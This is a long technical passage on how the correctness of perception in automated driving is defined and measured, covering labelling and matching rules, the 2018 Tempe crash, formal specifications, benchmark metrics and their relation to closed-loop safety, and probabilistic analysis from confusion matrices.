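Correct perception still lacked a general definition in 2026. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck", with requirements scattered over regulations, incident reports and unwritten expectations. It proposes that large general-purpose AI models draft candidate requirements, which people and consistency checks then review. This could speed up the writing, but a requirement such as "brake for pedestrians" still doesn't define what counts as a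 pedestrian in the sensor data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also starts from the missing definition, and uses perception contracts, which bound the estimates that a perception component may produce for a given true state.

### Choices behind the word "correct"

In practice, developers compare a detector's output with labels that people or other software have attached to recorded scenes. "Correct" then means that the output agrees with the labels under certain rules, which vary.

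The first difficulty is choosing the classes. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) discusses a scheme with separate classes for pedestrians and riders, in which anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle is therefore a pedestrian, and a cyclist waiting at a red light becomes one by putting a foot down. In a dark or blurred image, the labeller may not be able to see the foot. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people through video, instead groups walkers, cyclists and skaters together as targets. It treats people who are sitting or lying down as distractors, which don't count for or against a detector that finds them. A detector could therefore get a perfect score without ever detecting a person lying in the road.

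New kinds of objects make any list of objects out of date. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of electric scooters. Many datasets don't include them, so a detector would generally class the rider as a pedestrian. They also point out that a wrong label can make a network look worse than it is, or hide a mistake that the network learned from similar wrong labels.

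Next, the tester has to decide which objects count. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the decisions behind three counts: true positives (objects found), false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (misses). One decision is whether failing to detect a cyclist hidden behind a truck counts as a miss. If the labels come from a drone overhead, the reference data include the cyclist even though the car's camera could not see them. Hoss applies the checklist to the tracking test of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In nuScenes, an object gets a label only if it produced at least one laser or radar reflection, the labellers' instructions include "use best judgment", and the test ignores objects beyond a limit of 40 to 50 metres that depends on their class.

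### How the matching rule changes the count

Even with perfect labels, the tester needs a rule for pairing detections with real objects. One common rule pairs them if their centres are close enough, which in the nuScenes test means within 2 metres on the ground. That test also requires the same class. Another rule pairs them if their "intersection over union", the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

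This invented scene shows five road users from above. The truck is based on an example by Hoss. The first two rules in the table require a detection and an object to have the same class, and let each detection match only one object. The third compares the points nearest to the test car, accepts any class and lets one detection match several objects.

| Real object | Detector's output | Centres within 2 m | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Nearest points within 2 m |
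|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | "car", 0.3 m too far forward | found | found | found |
| Truck, 12 m long | "truck", covering only the rear 4 m | missed | missed | found |
| Cyclist | "pedestrian", 0.2 m too far forward | missed | missed | found |
| Pedestrian A | one "pedestrian" box, halfway between A and B | found | missed | found |
| Pedestrian B, 0.8 m from A | the same box | missed | missed | found |
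| **Misses** | | **3** | **4** | **0** |
| **False alarms** | | **2** | **3** | **0** |

The truck fails the first rule because the centres are 4 metres apart, and the second because the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. The pedestrians' boxes are 60 centimetres square, so an error of 40 centimetres passes the first rule but fails the second, because it cuts the overlap to 0.2. If the first rule accepted any class, the cyclist would count as found and the number of misses would fall to two.

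The detector's output is the same in every column, and the best rule depends on how the car uses that output. A car following the truck needs the position of the truck's rear, which the detector got right. The third rule suits that purpose, but it hides the detector's merging of two people who may walk off in different directions. It also hides the cyclist's wrong label, which matters if the car's software predicts that pedestrians will move slowly. Metrics that weight each error by its danger are meant to account for such differences.

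### Timing and changes between frames

A detection also has to arrive in time. The nuScenes test compares each detection with the scene as it was when the sensors recorded it, so processing time does not affect the score. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour moves 6 metres during a processing delay of 0.3 seconds.

Another choice is how to score gaps in detection. If a detector finds a pedestrian in nine frames, loses her for one and finds her again, nuScenes counts one miss. Hoss notes that a tester might deliberately ignore the gap if it makes no difference to the driving. Abrecht and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that detections may flicker in and out, or their confidence scores jump, although the scene has hardly changed. This makes it harder for the tracker, the software that links detections over time, to estimate how an object is moving. The consequences depend on how later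 software handles these changes, as a fatal crash in 2018 showed.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental automated driving system. The road was dry and had street lighting. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded:

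| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | – |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | – |
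| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency, holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The small drop in speed before the emergency was for a planned right turn. The human operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

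The system used an object's label to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. The woman was moving steadily across the road, but each time her label changed, the system lost the evidence of this movement and made a wrong prediction about her path.

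A rough calculation from the recorded figures shows that the car could just have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact. It was then a little under 50 metres away, and stopping from 45 miles per hour would have taken about 42 metres, given the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared and its limits on how quickly braking force could build up. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away.

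By then, the design of Uber's system ruled out hard braking. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared false alarms, and after the pause the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The design also didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the system might have predicted the woman's crossing from her movement if it had continuously labelled her "pedestrian".

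The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

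After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and removed the pause. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's rerun of the recorded sensor data with a later version. That version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because it labelled her correctly, the rerun doesn't show whether keeping the history would have been enough.

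### Why a frame-by-frame score misses this failure

The system's frame-by-frame score in the Tempe crash depends on what counts as correct. The system tracked the woman for the last 5.6 seconds before impact, so a test that ignores class would show no misses, while one that requires the label "pedestrian" would count every frame as a miss. If cyclists and pedestrians count as one class, as in *MOTChallenge*, the label was right for about 2.3 of the 5.6 seconds, or 41%.

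Like a confusion matrix, all three scores ignore the order of the frames. Suppose a detector labels five frames "vehicle" and five "other". If all the "vehicle" labels come first, the label changes once. If the labels alternate, it changes nine times, and Uber's software would have discarded the object's history each time. For the taxiing aircraft in the first section, the dangerous pattern was the same wrong label three times in a row, so a fixed penalty for changing labels would not fix the scores for every system.

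Standard test limits could also have hidden the problem. The range limits of nuScenes would have excluded everything before roughly the last two to three seconds, including almost all of the switching between "vehicle" and "other". nuScenes also scores only two frames per second, so it could miss most of the changes in a label that switches several times in 1.1 seconds.

### Checking stability instead of correctness

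Because nobody can write the full specification, researchers check properties that don't need it. The most studied is robustness to small pixel changes. For a network n and a reference image o₀, it requires

‖o − o₀‖ ≤ ε → n(o) = n(o₀),

where the left-hand side means that no pixel differs by more than ε. A proof tool can check this without any definition of a pedestrian. But the property covers only the immediate surroundings of chosen images, and it holds just as well if the label of the reference image is wrong. Nor can it apply to all images at once. Small steps lead from any image to any other, so the network would have to give every image the same label.

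*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) shows how little these neighbourhoods cover on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The provable neighbourhoods of the training images contained none of the test images. A new "1" can differ from the nearest "1" in the training set by more than it takes to fool the network.

Their alternative uses the activity of neurons inside the network. For each digit, they record which neurons are almost always active, and which almost always inactive, on the training images of that digit. They then prove that every input with this activation pattern receives the digit's label. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. A stricter pattern matches fewer images of other digits, but also fewer images of the right one. With the loosest setting, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero match the pattern for zero,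 but so do 20 images of other digits. A slightly stricter setting reduces these numbers to 775 and one. Because the patterns come from the trained network, they can also contain its errors. One test image labelled "7" in the dataset matches a proved pattern for "1".

Neither method deals with changes that a driver would consider minor but that alter many pixels substantially, such as a pedestrian wearing a different coat. Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed in their 2018 survey to compare scenes instead of pixels. If two scenes are similar in the ways that matter, the network should give similar outputs for their images. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports simulated driving tests that varied one feature at a time. In moderate fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, the detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. Five runs are too few to estimate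 a failure rate, but the results can help developers choose what to investigate. Requiring similar outputs for similar scenes is not enough, because a detector that never reports anybody would meet that requirement. Somebody also has to decide how thick the fog must be before missing a child no longer counts as a detector error.

### Temporal logic over detections

Temporal logic can express requirements on the sequence of outputs, such as a rule that no tracked object may change its label twice within a second. In Tempe, the car would have broken this rule about 3.8 seconds before impact, when it still had more than 70 metres to stop, if its tracker still treated the pedestrian as the same object. Because the rule was chosen after one crash, it might raise many false alarms elsewhere. It would also accept a wrong label that never changes.

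Requirements can also refer to the true state of the world. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes one for an aircraft's perception system during automatic take-off. Whenever a runway incursion occurs, meaning that something is on the runway that should not be there, the system's output must show it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. The timing and the probability are exact, but "runway incursion" has the grounding problem, so a tester can apply the formula only to data in which somebody has already marked the incursions.

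*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the definition with example images. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The statement "the gripper is not holding the object" becomes "the current embedding is within a distance ε of the embedding of a reference image of an empty gripper". In one example with ε = 0.409, four successive distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "always not holding" fails at the fourth because that distance exceeds ε, and the gripper has grasped the object by then.

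A concept can be defined without a formula by how close an observation's embedding is to the embeddings of reference pictures. In tests on several robot tasks, the results of this method agreed well with the true states, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness between embeddings may not match the intended meaning. The threshold for closeness must be calibrated on example data, and choosing different reference pictures can change what the rule means.

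### Taking the truth from another source

A second network can also supply the missing concept. Xie and colleagues call it a specification network. For a car with a driving network n and a separate stop-sign detector q, the requirement is

q(o) = "yes" → n(o) = "decelerate".

A proof tool can check this for all images. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits, not on a driving system. Tools have been slow to support it. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that the standard language for stating network properties cannot express a property that involves several networks.

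The weakness is that q can be wrong. If both networks fail to recognize a snow-covered sign, q outputs "no" and the requirement is vacuously true. Xie and colleagues recommend training q on different data, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators might one day provide such networks. Using different data and designs makes shared mistakes less likely, but images that are hard for one network are often hard for another.

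A simulator has an advantage here, because it knows what it has drawn. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use this to define the truth. In the notation of the first section, g turns a scene s into an image and h is the perception component. The requirement is that for every scene the simulator can produce,

‖s − h(g(s))‖ ≤ ε,

so perception must recover the scene to within a tolerance ε. The scene may include the number of pedestrians and their positions, and the tester can leave out details that don't matter. "Pedestrian" now has an exact meaning, but only as something that this simulator draws. The requirement omits every kind of person and street that the simulator lacks, and a proof needs the simulator itself in logical form. The demonstration problem in *CAMUS* is tiny: obstacles are single white pixels on a black background, and the network must react if one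 is in the lower half.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses human performance as the standard instead. This fits the original argument, because the task was to imitate human sight. It also gives a natural limit for the fog, since the detector should find a child for as long as people can. But people disagree about what unclear images show, and they can be wrong even when the image is clear, as the remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

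A perception standard based on human performance depends on what the people are shown. In video of the Tempe crash, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If testers had set the standard by showing people the video, a detector could have met it by detecting her at about 38 metres, too late for the car to stop within the system's braking limits.

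## Do better perception scores mean a safer system?

After a matching rule sorts a detector's results into correct detections, false alarms and misses, developers usually combine the counts into one score and use it to rank detectors. A higher score means fewer errors on the test data, but the number of collisions also depends on which errors remain and how the rest of the system responds to them.

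### How average precision works

A detector attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each box it outputs. To compute average precision (AP) for one class, the tester sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list, noting after each box the precision so far (the share of boxes that are correct) and the recall so far (the share of real objects found). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Waymo's benchmark uses, which takes the best precision at each recall level or any higher one.

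Here is an invented test with four real cars and four boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.6 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.5 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The first two steps in recall count at a precision of 1 and the third at 0.75, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The detector never finds the fourth car, so the last quarter of the recall axis adds nothing. The calculation doesn't use that car's position or motion, so AP is 0.69 whether the car is parked 80 metres away or braking hard just ahead.

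Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision (AP) scores for all classes. In a dataset with 1,000 cars and 100 pedestrians, missing one pedestrian lowers mAP roughly ten times as much as missing one car, but only because pedestrians are rarer in the data. A pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as one just in front of the car.

The nuScenes benchmark has a broader score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of it is mAP, and the other half reflects how accurately the matched boxes give an object's position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) removed five vehicles from the detections in each scene and found that NDS was about the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

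### Early comparisons with driving

For end-to-end networks, the open-loop score usually measures how far the network's steering or planned path is from an expert driver's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 such networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed when it drove by itself.

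A correlation coefficient is 0 if two quantities have no linear relation and 1 or −1 if their values lie exactly on a straight line. (The correlations below omit the minus sign when lower error goes with better driving.) For the better half of the networks, the correlation between steering error and driving performance was only 0.39. Two networks had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

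The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test also used images from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a front camera records after the car has turned away from its proper heading, so the test included situations that a network's own mistakes could cause.

The taxiing example in the first section suggests another improvement, adding up errors over consecutive steps so that opposite errors cancel. Codevilla and colleagues tried this and were surprised that it didn't help. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) had more success with a similar idea. It feeds the predicted steering, throttle and braking into a model of the car's motion and compares the resulting path with the expert's. The path errors tracked closed-loop success better than errors in the separate commands did.

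Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that open-loop and closed-loop scores can even move in opposite directions. They tested planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on the nuPlan benchmark, which supplies perfect information about surrounding objects. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
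|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rule, over 20 years old | 38 | 77 |
| Small network without information about other road users | 86 | 54 |
| Improved rule-based planner | 42 | 92 |
| Improved rule-based planner plus a network | 84 | 92 |

The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The small network got the best score of any planner in the comparison. Its only inputs were the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion, so it could not have braked for a pedestrian.

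The last planner uses a network to adjust the path only after the first two seconds. The network doubled the open-loop score but didn't change how the simulated car drove, because the car's steering and speed depend only on those first two seconds.

The rule-based traffic in the closed-loop test probably gave the simple planner only a small advantage. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's own paper, warns that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to the planner's. But the planner still scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements instead.

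### Results on current benchmarks

NAVSIM, the benchmark of short plans from the first section, was a response to such findings. It scores each four-second plan on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision, rather than on distance from the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.90 across eight driving models. Among seven models with published distances from the expert's path, that distance did not correlate significantly with their closed-loop driving.

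The 0.90 correlation is encouraging but imprecise. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, based on a standard approximation. The models also differ in sensors and training data, and repeated runs of one model can differ by about 5 points out of 100.

NAVSIM's collision score predicted the closed-loop driving score less well than its total score did. The collision score's rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the progress score. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so the collision score barely distinguishes them, and with so few models the difference between 0.45 and 0.83 could be chance. The closed-loop score also combines safety with the share of the route completed, so it isn't surprising that progress predicts it.

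SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight models and came third overall on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving. Their own figures cast doubt on that explanation, because SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score, above two models that beat it in the closed loop. The version of the driving score they used also leaves out the penalty for driving slowly.

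*iPad* (2025) compared two versions of the same driving model, each at 20 saved stages of training. Again, the overall open-loop score and the progress score rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision scores fell. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that other road users in the open-loop test follow their recorded paths and never react to the car. For example, a replayed vehicle behind the car drives into it when a human driver would brake.

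Open-loop scores can still identify a very poor model. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five end-to-end models. The one with the largest path error also performed worst in the closed loop, but the one with the smallest path error did not perform best.

NAVSIM's second version adds images rendered in advance from positions near the human driver's path, much as Codevilla and colleagues added side cameras. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the new scores agree strongly with closed-loop scores on nuPlan, especially for learned planners. But Gao and colleagues point out that the model still never receives an image that results from its own plan.

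### Models that use language

Some recent driving models can answer questions about a scene or write out their reasoning before they act. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested vision-language models on three levels of open-loop tasks and then had them drive in simulation. Scores on the most basic level, relating words to objects in the image, had a rank correlation of 0.66 with driving performance. The correlation was 0.60 for combining information across the scene and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. High scores on reasoning questions are therefore weaker evidence of good driving than high scores on locating objects in the image.

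*VLADriveBench* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which also output a path or control commands. It replaced one model's written reasoning with text that called for acceleration. In the open-loop test the planned paths became longer, as expected, but in the closed loop the car drove slightly slower, at 6.35 metres per second instead of 6.45. This result, from three runs, was one exception, as the open-loop and closed-loop results broadly matched.

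Driving performance also depends on how often the network runs. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) ran the same trained network at 10 and 20 updates per second. The faster rate raised the share of the route completed from 82% to 94% and cut red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. The combined driving score barely changed, because the car committed more violations in total over the longer distance. An open-loop test that feeds the network one recorded image at a time would score both rates identically.

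### Do detection scores predict collisions?

Perception scores track driving performance more closely for object detectors that feed a separate planner. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 laser-based detectors in the same simulated car, driving each along 36 routes. AP correlated at 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. For NDS, the figures were 0.85 and 0.91. Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96.

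Two features of the study probably raised these figures. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each taken halfway through training and at the end, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. More importantly, Schreier and colleagues computed each detector's scores on the drives in which it was used, so the scores reflected the situations its errors had led to, unlike scores from a fixed dataset.

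*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how strongly detection scores correlated with the collision rate in an earlier closed-loop study by the same group. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for the group's own score, which adds to NDS a check that the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object's near side. If a box is a metre too far away, the planner may brake too late, whereas a box that is a metre too close mostly causes unnecessary caution. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) builds a similar rule into AP, counting a detection as a miss if it puts the object's nearest surface too far behind the real one.

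Liao and colleagues also changed the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, to give more weight to the near side of objects. The model's collision rate fell by nearly 30%. This result comes from changing the perception training and measuring the effect on the planned driving, rather than from a correlation between existing detectors.

### Scoring the change in the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed measuring a detector's errors by their effect on a planner. Their planner is a network trained to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the surrounding objects. The tester runs it twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Each run gives a probability for every position on a grid around the car at each future moment. The score, called PKL, adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities over those moments,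 measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a perfect detector scores zero.

PKL gives more weight to near and fast vehicles without anyone having to set those weights. By this measure, a leading detector of the time did worst when it reported a nonexistent vehicle directly in front of the car. Reporting nonexistent pedestrians hardly affected the score while the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues also showed people 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and 79% of the 730 answers matched PKL. Some respondents' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

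PKL depends heavily on its planner. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that this planner receives no route, so it may lack the information to choose between turning left and right at an intersection. PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. For example, a plan that passes an obstacle on the left may differ greatly from one that passes it on the right, even when both are safe.

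Schreier and colleagues tested a simpler score of this kind, the average distance between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detections. Its correlation was 0.78 with the driving score, slightly below AP's, and 0.77 with collisions, well below AP's 0.90. They didn't test PKL itself, and they used only one planner. Still, the result shows that including a planner in a score doesn't automatically make it better at predicting collisions.

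### Scoring collision risk and severity

Other metrics replace the planner with explicit rules about collisions. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a metric that predicts where each object and the car will be over slightly more than the car's braking time. If an undetected object would come closer than a safe distance, the metric multiplies the score for that frame by a factor that depends on the likely impact: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 for a probable death. The metric also accounts for how long the detector takes to find an object.

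EPSM, a later metric from the same group, weights each missed object by the product of two numbers: how critical the object is, based mainly on the time to a collision, and how severe the injuries would be, based on statistical models of real accidents. The worst miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, so that many correct detections can't hide it. EPSM also includes lane detection, because a missed car in the next lane matters more if the system has misjudged where its own lane is. Gamerdinger and colleagues chose the factor of 16 and the time thresholds themselves, and tested the metric on a dataset of accident scenes rather than by using the detectors to control a vehicle.

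### A worked example: braking effort

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors as the braking they would require or cause. For a stationary object in the car's path, the necessary braking is

a = v² / (2(R − v t)),

where v is the car's speed, R is the distance to the object and t is the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. The car covers the distance v t before it starts to brake, so the brackets hold the distance left for stopping.

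Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the dataset has two labelled frames per second. The detector makes the same kind of error in four successive frames:

| Frame | Distance to object | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 m | 100 / (2 × 25) = 2.0 |
| 2 | 23 m | 100 / (2 × 20) = 2.5 |
| 3 | 18 m | 100 / (2 × 15) = 3.3 |
| 4 | 13 m | 100 / (2 × 10) = 5.0 |

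If the detector misses a real pedestrian, the score is 5.0 metres per second squared, the highest value. Kaul and colleagues class a miss as critical at 4 or more and as imminent above 6.

If the object is a false detection, the score is the average braking multiplied by its duration, because needless braking does more harm the longer it lasts. The average is 3.2 metres per second squared over four frames lasting 2 seconds, so the score is a speed loss of 6.4 metres per second (23 km/h). Scores above 5 are in the most serious class for false detections.

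Now suppose the detector misses a parked car in the same lane at 78, 73, 68 and 63 metres and then finds it. The highest braking value is 100 / (2 × 60) = 0.8, which is in the safe class. AP would treat these four misses like the four pedestrian misses, apart from the effect of class size.

A separate score for steering gives the smallest sideways acceleration that would avoid the collision, since a gentle lane change may be enough when the car would otherwise have to brake hard.

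### Weaknesses of scores from recordings

The formula treats every frame as if the car were about to respond to the object, but in recorded data the detector under test doesn't affect how the car moves. In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples, a detector misses the vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds. The score peaks at only 2.4 metres per second squared because the recorded car slowed to a stop behind that vehicle anyway, whereas a car relying on this detector might have kept going.

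False detections have the opposite problem. The recorded car doesn't brake for an object that isn't there, so the score counts the same needless braking again in every frame. The largest score for a single false car was 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h, which is far more speed than any road car could lose by braking.

The interval between frames matters too. If the detector in the worked example first found the pedestrian half a second after the fourth frame, the distance would be 8 metres and the necessary braking 10 metres per second squared, about the physical limit. The score would still be 5.0, because it covers only frames in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

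The results also depend on a filter that decides which objects the car could hit. Kaul and colleagues' main filter allows for any movement within certain limits of acceleration and ignores lanes. With this filter, 2,946 misses on nuScenes were critical or worse, compared with 47 under a stricter filter that assumes one predicted path for each vehicle. Under the main filter, about 90% of the critical misses of other cars involved vehicles outside the car's own path, and half of those were more than 20 metres to the side. However, the stricter filter can exclude a car that is about to swerve.

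### The case for early use

Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth a closer look, but state that the scores do not replace closed-loop tests. The scores need only the detector's output and labelled recordings, so a team can use them before it has a planner or controller to test the detector with. Open-loop scoring was also faster in the experiment by Schreier and colleagues, taking about four minutes per detector, while the closed-loop test took three days. Guan and colleagues advise researchers to support claims about a driving model with at least one score from real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

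Consequence-weighted scores can also reveal differences that simple counts miss. On nuScenes, the Megvii detector, combined with the AB3DMOT tracker, produced fewer false cars than the CenterPoint detector (36,239 against 40,172), but its false cars lasted longer and caused about 50% more needless braking in total. A third detector, BEVFusion, caused less than an eighth as much needless braking as either, but its missed cars required the most braking of the three. All three ran with the same confidence threshold of 0.1, although their confidence values aren't directly comparable. A higher threshold removes false objects but also causes more misses, so some of their differences may come from this setting.

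## How do classification errors add up to a probability of failure?

A calculation can include the effects of a perception error on later frames, unlike a score from recordings. The engineer needs to know how often the perception component gives each label, what the controller does with each label, and how the vehicle moves. The engineer can then work out the probability of every possible sequence of events and add the probabilities of those that break the requirement. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to do this with an ordinary confusion matrix.

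### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Their method builds a Markov chain, which is a model that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The construction goes as follows:

1. Fix the true class of the object ahead, and divide the vehicle's possible positions and speeds into a finite number of states.
2. Divide each count in the confusion matrix by the total for its true class. This gives the chance of each label when the object belongs to that class.
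3. For each state and each label, look up the controller's action and the state that the vehicle reaches next.
4. Give that move the probability of the label. If several labels lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.
5. Write the requirement in temporal logic and pass it, with the chain, to a probabilistic model checker. This is a program that computes the probability that a run of the chain satisfies a formula.

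Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can handle chains with billions of states. The size of the neural network doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the network's table of errors.

The chain computes how often the vehicle reaches each state, which the confusion matrix doesn't include. But it draws a new label at every step, independently of the earlier ones, so it doesn't recover the order of the errors. Assuming independence can change the computed probability of failure by several orders of magnitude.

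### A car and a pedestrian

In the example by Badithela and colleagues, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. There is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing beside cell 57. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there. It must never stop in an earlier cell.

The car's speed is the number of cells it covers per step, and it can change by at most one per step. The label "pedestrian" makes the controller brake for a stop in cell 56. The label "object" makes it slow down to a speed of 1 and continue, and "empty" makes it speed up to its maximum. The perception component has these illustrative error rates:

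| True class | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled object | Labelled empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts at the beginning of the road with a speed of 10. If it slows down at every step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops exactly in cell 56, so it has no step to spare. For the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, and one of these labels appears with probability 12/15. At the tenth step only "pedestrian" will do, because "object" would keep the car rolling at a speed of 1. The probability of a correct stop is therefore

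(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895.

The perception component recognises the pedestrian two times out of three, but the car stops correctly in only about one run in eleven. Badithela and colleagues print this probability as 0.895, evidently a misprint for 0.0895.

A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop within one step, so only the last label before cell 56 matters and the probability is 10/15, or 67%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. In general, the car is less likely to stop for the pedestrian as its starting speed and maximum speed rise, because it receives fewer labels before the crossing and has less time to recover from a wrong one.

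Better recall makes a correct stop more likely, but recall must be very close to 1 before failures become rare. Suppose the perception component recognises the pedestrian with probability r (its recall) and splits its errors evenly between "object" and "empty". From a speed of 10, the chance of a correct stop is then r × ((1 + r)/2)⁹, which is 57% for a recall of 0.9 and 95% for a recall of 0.99. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million would require no more than about one wrong label in five million.

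A developer can't solve the problem by maximising recall alone, either. A perception component that labels everything "pedestrian" has perfect recall for pedestrians, but the car then also stops when nobody is there, which breaks another requirement. The table below shows this for the slow car, using Badithela and colleagues' formula for turning precision and recall into a confusion matrix. It assumes the three true classes are equally common.

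| Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 99% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 70% | 2% |

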